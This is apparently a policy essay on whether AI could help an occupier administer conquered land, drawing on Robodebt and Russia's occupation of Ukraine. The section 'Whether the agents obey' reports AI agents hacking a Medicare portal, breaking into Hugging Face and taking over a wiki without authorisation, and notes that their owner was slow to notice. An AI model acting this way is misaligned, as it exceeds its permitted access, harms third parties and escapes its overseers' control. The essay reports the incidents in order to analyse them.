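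When only 1 per cent of people cheat, the software must wrongly accuse no more than one honest person in 1,000 to keep the innocent below a tenth of those accused. Good AI might manage that with reliable records. Widespread evasion, which an occupier should expect, makes each accusation more likely to be true. But software that wrongly accused 5 per cent of honest people would still accuse 160,000 of them, and the occupier would also have to deal with 760,000 guilty people.

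Human review can remove many errors, but it takes staff. The Australian settlement lets claimants choose between a quick fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses, and the assessments will continue until mid-2028. Administering the scheme may cost up to A$60 million, or about A$480 per registered claimant. The original letters cost far less to send, which is why governments find such software attractive.

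### AI agents in government offices

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching files, filling in forms and writing to applicants, could handle much more of an office's work than the welfare software of the 2010s. But few measurements have been published, and most cover assistants that help officials rather than agents that decide cases.

In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In 2025 a British tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish government consultation into themes, with results close to those of human analysts. AI models have improved a great deal since these trials, so the results probably understate what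 an office could achieve now.

The American Department of Veterans Affairs had less success in 2025 with a tool that used AI to pick out contracts to cancel. ProPublica found that the tool had valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. The programmer had let the model read only the beginning of each contract. A stronger model with the same restriction might also have guessed badly.

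In July 2026 Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advised organisations to give AI agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, and to monitor their decisions continuously. An occupier that followed this advice would need trustworthy supervisors and people who understood the territory well enough to recognise a wrong decision.

### Whether the agents obey

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI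 found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The warning went to a public inbox at Services Australia, the successor to the department that had run Robodebt, and nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government now plans an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties.

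Another OpenAI agent spent days breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

These agents were not government systems, and an occupier could restrict its own agents more tightly. Serious incidents also seem very rare compared with the number of runs. But an administration makes many decisions. Ten a year for each of the 6 million people in the earlier example would total 60 million, and one serious incident per 10 million decisions would mean six a year. An agent ordered to raise revenue might invent debts, and one ordered to clear a backlog might close files that nobody had read.

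The agent in the Medicare case kept pursuing its task, but by means its owner had not authorised. This kind of disobedience would not protect an occupied population and could worsen its treatment. Outsiders exposed or contained some of the OpenAI incidents before the company acted, so an occupier might also be slow to find out. In an occupied territory, the inhabitants would often be the first outsiders to notice, but the occupier might have stopped reading their complaints.

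### Work that software leaves undone

Robodebt could compare two sets of figures because employers had already reported wages to the tax office. Where employers pay in cash, somebody has to visit the workshop and count the workers. Inspectors also have to test water, look inside food stores and check whether a clinic that claims money has any patients.

Settling a dispute takes more than a ruling. Suppose two families claim the same field and the land register has burned. An AI judge could take statements in any language and decide within minutes, which might appeal to people used to slow or corrupt courts. But it would depend on witnesses who may see nothing wrong with lying to an occupier. If the losing family stays on the land, someone has to remove them. Inhabitants could also take their disputes to village elders or the resistance, and the occupier would then lose authority and a source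 of information.

Physical services need the most staff. Suppose the territory of 6 million has 300,000 public employees, of whom 30,000 mainly decide cases and keep records while the rest teach, nurse, repair pipes or collect rubbish. Software that did nine tenths of the office work would replace 27,000 people. The occupier would still need the other 273,000, and would have to recruit nearly all of them from the population or build machines to do their jobs.

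## Russian rule in occupied Ukraine since 2014

Russia's occupation of about a fifth of Ukraine comes closer to being automated than any other today. Russia's security service can monitor almost all internet traffic there, street cameras reportedly recognise faces, and residents need a Russian passport to get medical care or register a SIM card. But Russia is still short of doctors, teachers and officials there, and pays people to move from Russia.

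In 2024, a Ukrainian ministry counted nearly 6 million people living under Russian rule, more than 1.5 million of them children. Kosenko and Liberman estimate 5 million at most. Outsiders can't check either number, because Russia keeps out independent journalists and United Nations monitors. They rely on refugees, secret phone calls, Russian official statements and Ukrainian intelligence, which has reasons to make the occupation look brutal and weak.

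### Three kinds of territory

*Russia's Coercive Occupation of Ukraine* (Gittoes, 2026), a New Lines Institute report, separates Crimea from the parts of eastern Ukraine that Russia has controlled since 2014 and from the land it has taken since 2022. Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea in February 2014, and Russia annexed it the next month. In parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, the industrial regions known together as the Donbas, Russia ruled through local proxies that called themselves people's republics, and denied its role. It annexed these areas only in September 2022, along with the land it had taken in that year's invasion, including the port of Mariupol and parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia.

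Jade McGlynn, a researcher at King's College London who interviews people involved in the resistance, says in Meduza's *Ukrainian resistance to occupation has gone underground after years of brutal repression* (2026) that Crimea works much like Russia itself. Civilians detained there tend to reach a court fairly quickly, while someone seized in Mariupol by the FSB, Russia's internal security service, is more likely to disappear. She says that gangsters have run the Donbas republics since 2014 and that the authorities there watch people less closely than in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, which are closer to a police state.

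Russia found plenty of proxies in Crimea and the Donbas in 2014. But in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia in 2022, it did not trust the officials already in office and at first found few usable collaborators, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Occupation in Southern Ukraine*. It set up "military-civil administrations" and sent its own officials to support the local recruits.

Sergey Kiriyenko, a deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, has since been trying to impose one system on all occupied territory outside Crimea, but he has not fully succeeded. Yevgeny Balitsky, the Russian-installed governor of occupied Zaporizhzhia, has disobeyed the Kremlin several times, and McGlynn says that corruption and incompetence give residents ways around the rules. Automated permits would remove the clerk who takes a bribe, so they might tighten control in ways that more police would not.

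### Local and imported staff

In *Occupation*, a study of Russian rule, the political scientist David Lewis found that some of the Ukrainians who took posts were pro-Russian, but most wanted a career or better pay, or resented the politicians who had removed or blocked them (reviewed in Richardson, *Silent terror*, 2025). Others had few alternatives, saw their jobs as politically neutral or were coerced. Of the 112 people Moscow had appointed to public posts by September 2022, 12 had faced criminal charges, convictions or other legal trouble, according to Meduza's *Who governs Ukrainian territories when Russians come* (2022).

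Nobody has published a full count of local and imported staff, but several partial counts exist. The Ukraine Media Center's *Russians are replacing Ukrainians in leadership positions in the occupied territories* (2026) summarises a study of the Donetsk and Luhansk "governments" by the Ukrainian outlet Realnaya Gazeta. NV's *Russian judges help enforce occupation of Ukraine* reports that two Ukrainian research groups traced judges by reading hundreds of rulings. The figures for doctors and teachers come from occupation officials quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Resettlement Strategy in Occupied Ukraine* (2026).

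| Group | Russians | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Known members of the first administrations in Kherson, Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv, 2022 | 6 of 21 | Meduza |
| Donetsk and Luhansk "governments", 2014 | 3% | Ukraine Media Center |
| Donetsk and Luhansk "governments", 2026 | 35% | Ukraine Media Center |
| Judges from four Russian regions | at least 57 | NV |
| Medical staff on a bonus scheme in Luhansk, 2023–26 | 96, including 50 due in 2026 | Institute for the Study of War |
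| Teachers on a similar scheme who started in Donetsk in autumn 2025 | 3 | Institute for the Study of War |

The percentages are rough. The summary gives the same figures for Donetsk and Luhansk, but also says that Russians predominated in Donetsk from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with a starting share of 3 per cent. The direction of change is more believable, because *Thresholds of Survival*, McGlynn's January 2026 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the Kremlin replacing local elites with Russian technocrats. Russians now control the economy and security in the Donbas governments, but after twelve years about two thirds of their members are still local.

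Russia distrusts its collaborators, so it has put other people above them. FSB officers hold leading posts in the administrations and supervise the local recruits, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russian administration in the occupied territories of Ukraine*. It is unclear how many soldiers and police Russia uses as a garrison, because the army that guards the territory is also fighting on the front line.

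Since 2022, each occupied region, city or district has had a Russian region as its patron, responsible for helping to rebuild it. CSIS describes this as a market in loyalty, in which the patron regions' governors show their devotion to the Kremlin and gain captive customers for inferior goods and services.

Russia has attracted few professionals with money. Doctors, teachers and others who move for at least five years to a place with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants get a one-off bonus of 2 million roubles (about $27,000). A former adviser to Mariupol's Ukrainian mayor puts the city's average wage at 18,000 to 20,000 roubles a month, so the bonus is worth more than eight years' local pay. Paying it to all 96 medical staff in Luhansk would cost 192 million roubles, less than 0.1 per cent of what Russia plans to spend in a single year on restoring the four regions it annexed in 2022. Russia could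 easily afford many more doctors on these terms, but too few want to come. The table excludes others who work in the territory on short rotations.

The danger must put some Russians off working in occupied Ukraine. Insurance records suggest that at least 93 Russian civil servants and volunteers were killed or injured there in 2023, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 100 Russian officials and volunteers reportedly killed or injured* (2024).

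Ukrainians who take these jobs risk prosecution if Ukraine regains the territory. A law of March 2022 forbids, among other things, holding any post in an occupation administration or running a school under it (Hedenskog 2026, *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine*). Penalties go up to life imprisonment where collaboration has caused deaths. Human rights activists object that the law is so broad that it covers firefighters, whose work protects other Ukrainians. The law probably worsens Russia's shortage of local staff, but it also gives people who have already taken a post a strong reason to hope that Ukraine never regains control.

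### From the passport to the shop till

Passportisation means pressing an occupied population to take the occupier's citizenship, usually by tying services to it. Under a Russian law of April 2023, residents who did not become citizens by July 2024 would count as foreigners or stateless people. A decree of March 2025 set a new deadline of 10 September 2025, which suggests that some people had held out. Those without a Russian passport can lose access to healthcare, jobs and their own property, and face deportation.

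Residents also need Russian citizenship to register a SIM card, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and CSIS adds that they have to give biometric data. Russia has rerouted the territory's internet traffic through its own networks, where an interception system called SORM gives the FSB access to it. McGlynn says officers can read unencrypted messages as people send them. With encrypted messages they can see only the metadata, such as when a phone connected, but that can be enough to make a phone stand out if someone switches it on every few weeks to send pictures.

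On 1 September 2025 Russia introduced an app called Max in occupied Ukraine. It combines banking, messaging and public services, and CSIS reports that it automatically shares its data with SORM, Russia's state surveillance system.

A related system, ID MAX, extends identity checks to shops. The administration of Henichesk, a town in the Kherson region, told businesses to install it by 22 December 2025, according to UNN's *Occupiers launch ID MAX system for total surveillance in temporarily occupied territories*, whose account comes from the Center for National Resistance, a Ukrainian military body. The Center says ID MAX compares a customer's face with Russian state databases and records who bought something, where and when, so that officials can reconstruct people's movements and contacts. The Henichesk document describes the system as recommended and intended for checking customers' ages.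 The Center says shops have no choice, but it bases this on its own reading of Russian law.

Much of the evidence on street surveillance also comes from Ukrainian military intelligence. Gittoes relies on people who run the agency's chatbot, through which residents can report anonymously. They describe face-recognition cameras, official access to private cameras, and checkpoints between city districts where soldiers search cars and phones. McGlynn's interviews support the account of phone searches. She says that having the encrypted app Signal on a phone is reason enough for the security services to take its owner to "the basement", the local term for torture.

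Suppose a woman in Melitopol photographs a convoy and sends the picture to a contact in the Ukrainian army over an encrypted chat. Network records show that a phone registered in her name was online at 9:14, and a camera may show her beside the road, but neither shows what she sent. To find out, an officer has to search her phone or question her, or a neighbour has to report seeing her take the picture.

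For this reason Russia uses the technology alongside its police and informants, not in place of them. The chatbot's staff say that soldiers, the National Guard, police and the FSB all patrol the streets, and that both local residents and Russian settlers inform on their neighbours, sometimes starting conversations to draw out pro-Ukrainian views. The UN's human rights office has identified 161 official and 42 unofficial places of detention in occupied Ukraine and Russia, all of which need guards. Software replaces some labour, but it mostly does work that nobody did before, because Russia would probably never have hired the enormous staff needed to follow the metadata of millions of phones by hand.

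Some of Russia's biggest successes against the resistance owed little to advanced technology. Before the invasion, Ukraine had organised stay-behind resistance cells and filled them with patriotic people from civic groups, whom Russia already had on its lists. Russian officers went to their homes, and torturing one member of a cell could expose the others.

Better information about residents has not made Russian punishment more restrained. The UN counted at least 15,250 civilians detained between February 2022 and August 2025, about one for every 400 inhabitants. CSIS reports sentences of 10 to 30 years for people who had often done little more than watch Ukrainian media or repost something. In Iraq, soldiers who knew little about the population rounded up whole villages. Russia knows enough about individuals to punish them for acts that an army in 2003 would never have noticed. This punishment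 is selective, but residents still can't feel safe by staying away from armed groups, because an old post may be enough to get them arrested.

### What remains of the resistance

In early 2022 crowds protested in Kherson and Melitopol, but the occupiers stopped the protests within days or weeks. By 2025 open defiance had almost disappeared. But according to France 24, McGlynn's data include 248 incidents between December 2024 and October 2025, among them car bombings, sabotage and at least 34 attempts to assassinate Russian officials.

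That is about three incidents every four days. Relative to population, Iraqi insurgents attacked roughly 60 times as often at their peak in 2007. People involved in the Ukrainian resistance told McGlynn that only about 20 per cent of its acts become public. If the same share applied to violent incidents, the Iraqi rate would still be about 12 times the Ukrainian rate.

The comparison makes the resistance look weaker than it is, because most of its important work is sending information. Someone who reports where an ammunition convoy has parked can prompt a Ukrainian strike, which will then appear to be the army's work rather than the resistance's. McGlynn says the information shapes fighting near the front, although the coordinators and officials she interviewed have an interest in saying so. Richardson concludes that sabotage and assassinations have done some damage but have not caused the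 Russians problems they cannot overcome.

Surveillance therefore seems to have reduced open protest far more than spying for Ukraine. This might not hold in a completely conquered country, where residents would have no friendly army to send target coordinates to. McGlynn says Ukrainians who send coordinates now act mostly out of hatred for the occupier, because many gave up hope of an early liberation after 2023.

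The networks have also changed to survive interrogation. In what CSIS calls the "puzzle system", agents don't know one another, and coordinators pass each of them narrow tasks from analysts in unoccupied Ukraine. An agent who breaks under torture can name few others. CSIS recommends three to five coordinators for each district of about 700,000 people, or 26 to 43 for the whole territory. Finding so few coordinators among 6 million people is difficult even with good cameras, unless they make a mistake.

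Technology causes some of those mistakes. The resistance relies mainly on secret Telegram chats, and CSIS warns that some reporting tools store data that Russian systems can trace. *The Trap Closes* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, argues that some Western support has made the situation worse.

Passportisation gives Russia records on people it distrusts, but the genuine papers it provides can also help the resistance. Artem Timofeev, from Donetsk, took a Russian passport so that he could travel freely, then organised logistics for Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025.

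### Emptying and resettling towns

According to Richardson, up to half the pre-war population, or as many as four million people, fled the four regions that Russia annexed in 2022. Before the invasion, surveys found that about 70 per cent of people in south-eastern Ukraine rejected unification with Russia. Those who left were probably more hostile to Russia than those who stayed, so their flight made the territory easier to control.

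Displacement also reduced the number of people Russia had to police. Sievierodonetsk, in Luhansk, had 140,000 inhabitants and now has an estimated 45,000. At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, the garrison it would need fell from 2,800 to 900. Replacing two thirds of the original garrison with robots would have saved about as much manpower. But the town also lost most of its workers, including those who could keep its services running.

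Russia still displaces some people by force. Its drone attacks on civilians near the front drive people from their homes, and a UN inquiry called this a crime against humanity, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia has also moved children out of the territory. Hedenskog reports that a UN commission has verified more than 1,200 cases, while a Ukrainian government initiative counts at least 20,570. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the commission counts only cases it could confirm.

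Other people can't get out. *News from occupied Ukraine* (Taradiuk, 2026) reports that about 2,000 people remained in the front-line town of Oleshky in October 2026, with severe shortages of food, water and electricity. Mines, drones and Russian checkpoints made leaving very dangerous, and only 12 people from the town reached Ukrainian-held territory in September.

Russia takes many of the homes that people leave behind. Under a 2024 law in occupied Donetsk, officials can declare a flat "ownerless" if nobody has paid the bills or entered it in the Russian property register. The flat passes to the local administration after three months. By March 2026 officials had classed 13,000 flats and houses in Mariupol as ownerless. A federal law of December 2025 extended the practice to all four regions.

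These rules would be very easy to automate. A program with access to utility accounts and the property register could list every eligible flat overnight. Like Australia's Robodebt letters, the procedure makes the individual disprove the state's claim, and an owner who has fled abroad may never hear of the claim. Australia eventually had to treat such cases as mistakes, but in Mariupol they serve the policy by supplying flats, many of which the administration gives to soldiers, police and civil servants. The mayor's former adviser estimated in December 2025 that the administration was adding 100 to 200 flats a week to its stock.

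Newcomers can also buy homes with 2 per cent mortgages. Homes in one new Mariupol development, which the Leningrad region supports as the city's patron, cost 146,000 roubles per square metre, more than seven months of average local pay. A Russian planning institute says people from Russia have bought three quarters of the flats in Mariupol, presumably meaning those sold since Russia captured the city.

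Settlement has gone furthest in Crimea. Russian media say that more than 200,000 Russians have moved there since 2014, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks the true number is probably between 500,000 and one million. Plans for the rest of the territory are more modest, and Russia can give the flats in Mariupol to new owners much faster than it can replace the population. In March 2026 Russian planners proposed settling about 114,000 Russians in occupied Ukraine by 2045, or about 6,000 a year. The total is less than 3 per cent of the four million people who may have fled.

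### Services and federal spending

Sievierodonetsk reportedly relies on a single ambulance crew and medical staff who rotate in from Russia. Most remaining residents are elderly or otherwise vulnerable, so they need more care than those who left. In Mariupol, many districts get water only once every three days. War damage explains much of this, but staff shortages make the damage harder to repair. Russia may have complete records of who lives in Sievierodonetsk, but it would still need people to staff a second ambulance.

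Even so, Russia is spending heavily. The draft budget of autumn 2026 set aside 293.8 billion roubles to restore and develop the four regions in 2027, about 290 billion in 2028 and 282 billion in 2029, according to *На развитие ДНР и ЛНР выделят миллиарды рублей* (2026) by the state news agency RIA Novosti. This programme does not cover Crimea. Parliament later added 17 billion roubles for the occupied regions, according to Meduza's *Russian State Duma approves 2027–2029 federal budget in second reading* (2026). Putin signed the budget on 30 November.

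The 2027 sum is about $3.9 billion. If 2.4 million of the 6 million inhabitants live in Crimea, that is roughly 80,000 roubles for each person in the other regions, or about four months' average pay in Mariupol. The sum is large for the territory but small for Russia. Meduza's *Putin signs Russia’s 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026) reports that the same budget includes 17.1 trillion roubles for the military in 2027, which is 58 times as much.

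*More Taxes for More War* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that direct subsidies to occupied Donetsk were set to rise from 54.5 billion roubles in 2025 to 77.8 billion in 2026, and that Luhansk was due to receive 55.5 billion. The New Times reported a planned cut of 32.4 billion roubles in 2026 to a project for rebuilding infrastructure in the four regions. These figures cover different parts of the budget, but together they suggest that running the local administrations was taking a growing share of the money. None of these sums appears to cover the soldiers and FSB officers, so the full cost of control is probably much higher.

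### What Russia takes

Russian officials and businesses have taken a great deal of property. By the end of 2022, some 30,000 Ukrainian companies and other legal entities had appeared in the Russian corporate register. The Ukrainian steelmaker Metinvest says Russian groups stole up to $600 million worth of steel and other products from its plants. According to CSIS, Russia has been shipping seized grain and coal from Mariupol and has made residents exchange their Ukrainian money for roubles at less than the market rate.

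Nobody has published a reliable total, but the treasury probably loses money on the territory. Even if all the Metinvest goods had gone to the state, they would have covered only about 15 per cent of the restoration programme for 2027, and Russia could take them only once. Much of the profit goes to officials and well-connected businessmen, who may want the occupation to continue even though taxpayers lose money on it. The land also has military value because it connects Russia to Crimea.

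Russia also takes soldiers from the territories it occupies. The law of war forbids an occupier to conscript the inhabitants, but the UN reported in 2019 that Russia had conscripted 18,000 men in Crimea. By one estimate, 16 per cent of the prisoners of war that Ukraine holds come from the occupied territories, whose inhabitants make up about 4 per cent of the people under Russian rule. Their share of prisoners may overstate their share of the army, since men whom Russia forced to fight are probably more willing to surrender. Conscription also varies by region. Gittoes cites a figure of only about 150 recruits a year in occupied Zaporizhzhia, where Russia is trying to avoid unrest.

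Conscripting men from occupied Ukraine is politically safer for the Kremlin than recruiting in Moscow or St Petersburg, where it is more reluctant to anger families. But conscription also makes the occupied population harder to administer. A man who takes a Russian passport to keep his job must also register for military service, so he has good reason to avoid officials, work for cash or leave. An occupier with enough robots at the front could stop conscripting the inhabitants. It would then have one less use for them, but more of them might be willing to give it their real addresses.

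## Kuwait and Ukraine: what annexation costs abroad

Russia treats Mariupol as a Russian city, but most other governments still regard it as Ukrainian. Some restrict trade with Russia or send Ukraine weapons. Robots and software inside the territory would not reduce this foreign pressure, so it might restrain a conqueror that no longer needed collaborators.

### The rule against conquest

For most of history a victor gained legal title to the land it conquered, as *Aggressive Conquest and Territorial Title* describes. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A General Assembly declaration of 1970 added that no state may recognise territory taken by force as lawfully acquired. States also have a duty not to help maintain the situation created by the seizure. But in a 1971 opinion on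 South Africa's illegal rule in Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that other states should still accept records of births, deaths and marriages, so that non-recognition would not hurt the inhabitants.

An occupier that annexes territory is still bound by the law of occupation. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, inhabitants keep their protection whatever the occupier declares. The occupier may suspend laws that threaten its security, issue rules needed for orderly government, and use public land and buildings if it preserves their value. But it may not settle its own civilians there, deport the inhabitants or conscript them, and the older Hague rules forbid it to make them swear allegiance. Russia has imposed its own courts and laws and pressed residents to take Russian citizenship, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report of the UN Secretary-General*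 (2026).

None of these rules specifically forbids automated administration. An occupier could lawfully computerize a land register, but other governments may reject the documents its system issues. The European Union refuses Russian passports issued in occupied Ukraine, and using software to approve them faster would not make them valid for entry.

### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and installed a puppet government of supposed Kuwaiti officers. That government lasted only a few days before Iraq announced on 8 August that it was annexing Kuwait. On 9 August the Security Council voted 15–0 that the annexation had no legal validity. The Council had already banned nearly all trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait, so Iraq could not sell the oil it had seized. In December William Webster, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the embargo had stopped more than 90 per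 cent of Iraq's imports and 97 per cent of its exports. The economists Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott estimated the loss at roughly half of Iraq's national output.

Saddam Hussein still did not withdraw. The Council authorised force by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining, and a coalition that included more than half a million American troops drove his army out in February 1991. The annexation had lasted less than seven months. The United States spent about $61 billion on the war, and other governments reimbursed about $54 billion of it. Iraq paid $52.4 billion in compensation and did not finish paying until 2022.

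In November 1990 the Council also condemned Iraq's attempts to change Kuwait's population and destroy its civil records, and asked the Secretary-General to keep a certified copy of the population register as it stood the day before the invasion. An automated occupier that could rewrite the local register overnight still could not alter a copy in New York.

The world's strongest powers were able to reverse Iraq's annexation of Kuwait because they agreed to act. Agreement was easy because Iraq had no nuclear weapons or Security Council veto, and its army stood next to Saudi Arabia's oilfields. The country with the largest lead in AI would probably have both nuclear weapons and a veto, so Russia's experience is a better guide to what it would face.

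### Votes on Ukraine

Russia vetoed Security Council resolutions on its annexations in 2014 and 2022. That left the General Assembly, which can condemn an annexation but cannot order sanctions or send an army. The table gives the Assembly's main votes. PISM's *UN Condemns Russia's Annexation of Ukrainian Regions* is the source for the March 2022 vote, and the United Nations' *With 143 Votes in Favour, 5 Against, General Assembly Adopts Resolution* is the source for the October 2022 vote.

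| Date | Main subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Crimea's status | 100 | 11 | 58 |
| March 2022 | the invasion | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| October 2022 | the four new annexations | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| February 2023 | peace and Russian withdrawal | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| February 2025 | a just and lasting peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| February 2026 | ceasefire and lasting peace | 107 | 12 | 51 |

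In October 2022, 74 per cent of the UN's 193 members voted for a resolution asking states not to recognise Russia's annexations, although China and India abstained (UN News, *Ukraine*, 2022). In February 2025 only 48 per cent supported Ukraine's resolution, and the United States voted against it. The same day, the Security Council adopted an American resolution 10–0, with five European members abstaining, after Russia had blocked an amendment on Ukraine's territorial integrity (United Nations, 2025).

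Support recovered slightly to 55 per cent in the 2026 vote (United Nations' *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*). The United States had asked the Assembly to delete two paragraphs, including one on Ukraine's territorial integrity, according to Adnkronos' *Ukraine, UN General Assembly calls for immediate ceasefire and lasting peace* (2026). The Assembly kept them, and the United States, China, Brazil and India abstained (Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026)). In September 2026, 51 states signed a statement on Ukraine, 11 more than the year before, according to Кондратьева's report for Russian state television, *51 из 193 государств* (2026).

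The demands in the resolutions differed, so the falling numbers do not show that dozens of states now accept the annexations. Only a handful of governments, including North Korea's, have recognised any of Russia's claims. But many others, now including the United States, are unwilling to keep opposing Russia in public.

### What sanctions and arms have cost Russia

The first sanctions, in 2014, banned most Western business with Crimea and restricted loans and oil technology for Russia itself. Even Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, stayed out of Crimea until 2023 for fear of foreign penalties.

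Estimates of the damage to Russia's economy vary widely. In 2015 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions to reduce output by 1 to 1.5 per cent initially and by as much as 9 per cent in the medium term. The Russian economists Evsey Gurvich and Ilya Prilepskiy put the loss from financial sanctions at 2.4 per cent by 2017. By 2019 the IMF thought sanctions had taken only 0.2 percentage points a year off growth, less than a third of the effect of cheaper oil. The later estimates deserve more weight because the early IMF figure was a projection.

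The sanctions of 2022 were much heavier. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, roughly €210 billion of it in the European Union. Trade in goods between Russia and the EU fell from about €258 billion in 2021 to €68 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Russia's trade with China rose from about $147 billion to $245 billion, which offset around half of the loss.

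The IMF had forecast that Russian output would fall by 8.5 per cent in 2022. It fell by little more than 1 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending. According to a US Treasury analysis from late 2023, the economy was still more than 5 per cent smaller than forecast before the invasion. Russia's national output is about $2.2 trillion, so the gap is roughly $110 billion a year, or 28 times what Russia has budgeted to restore the four regions in 2027. This overstates the cost of annexation alone, because the gap includes other effects of the war. *Putin’s Ukraine peace plan* (Averre, 2026) reports that Russia's central bank expects growth of less than 1 per cent in 2026.

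Foreign arms did Russia more damage. According to the Kiel Institute, the United States had allocated about €64 billion in military aid to Ukraine by the end of 2024, and European countries about €62 billion. Averre cites an estimate that Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, including up to 450,000 deaths. Ukrainians did the fighting, but they could hardly have inflicted such losses without that equipment. Russia also faces two new NATO members around the Baltic, Finland and Sweden.

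Annexation also made it harder for Russia to compromise. In a March 2022 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, the political scientist Serhiy Kudelia expected Russia to hold its new territory as collateral and trade it for Ukrainian concessions. Six months later Putin wrote four regions into the Russian constitution, including land his army had never held, so a settlement along the front line would now leave Russia without some of the land it claims.

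### Whether the norm prevents conquest

Scholars broadly agree that conquest of whole countries has become rare. They disagree about how much conquest of parts of countries has declined, and whether the norm against conquest is responsible.

Mark Zacher, who did much to establish the idea of a "territorial integrity norm", counted 40 territorial wars between 1946 and 2000. Borders changed in 12 of them, or 30 per cent, compared with around 80 per cent in the three centuries before. He found no state that had successfully enlarged itself by force after 1976. In *State Death*, Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that disappeared between 1816 and 2000, about 50 of them through violence and nearly all of those before the end of the Second World War. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she credits norms for the sudden drop after the war.

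In *The Internationalists*, Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro put the turning point earlier, at the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. They argue that the pact made conquest illegitimate, though states accepted the change only after another world war. By their figures, the average state had a 1.33 per cent chance of losing territory to conquest in any year between 1816 and 1928, or about once in 75 years. After 1948 the chance fell to 0.17 per cent, or about once in 590 years.

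*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) disputes much of this, using more comprehensive data on conquest attempts. Attempts to take entire states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied large areas. Now they more often seize a small area quickly and hope the victim will not fight for it. The usual targets have few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war, and that the decline of war changed conquest rather than the other way round.

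The counts conflict less than they seem to. Zacher asked how often wars ended with new borders, so he gave little weight to an island that changed hands without a war. Hensel and Frederick, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, found that as the norm strengthened, states made fewer new claims and fewer disputes ended in conquest. That fits the argument of the norm's defenders, but nuclear weapons and American alliances spread during the same decades, so the cause is much harder to settle than the counts. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, also questions the post-war story by examining restraint among nineteenth-century empires.

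For a country with a large lead in AI, why leaders avoid conquest matters more than how often conquest happens. Leaders who believe it is wrong may still refrain when they have better weapons, but those who fear punishment by stronger states would lose their main reason for restraint if they had no stronger rival. Altman's evidence suggests another danger, because robots might make quick seizures easier. A few hundred machines could land on a thinly populated island overnight without killing anyone, and the victim would have to decide whether to start a war over it.

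Such places need little administration, so robots would add less there than in a large city. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that the material or ethnic value of land rarely explains recent seizures, and trace many of them to officers' career incentives. Generals would still have those incentives if they sent robots instead of soldiers.

### Peace plans that accept Russian gains

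An American-backed peace proposal of November 2025 would have rewarded Russia with part of the territory it had annexed. Under the text in The Star's *Draft of U.S.-backed peace proposal for Ukraine* (2025), Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk would be recognized as "de facto" Russian, including by the United States. De facto recognition means accepting that a government controls a place, but not that it has a legal right to it.

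The draft blurred that distinction. It required Ukraine to leave the part of Donetsk it still held, about a quarter of the region according to CSIS's *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*. The vacated land would be "internationally recognised" as Russian territory but demilitarised, and Russian forces would not enter it (Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 28 points of the US peace plan for Ukraine*). Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov later suggested that Russia could use police and its National Guard there instead of the army. An agreement of this kind would also have to specify whether an armed police robot counts as a military force.

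Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes a new American plan reported that October. The plan would ease sanctions on Russia and perhaps renew its gas sales to Europe, while Ukraine would give up joining NATO in return for investment and EU membership. Kyiv was ready for a ceasefire along the front line but refused to surrender territory. In November, American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it could join NATO after all. *US floated idea of Ukraine ceding Donbas for NATO membership, Zelenskiy says* (Harmash, 2026) reports that Zelensky said he would hold a referendum on a full package, with security guarantees and money to rebuild.

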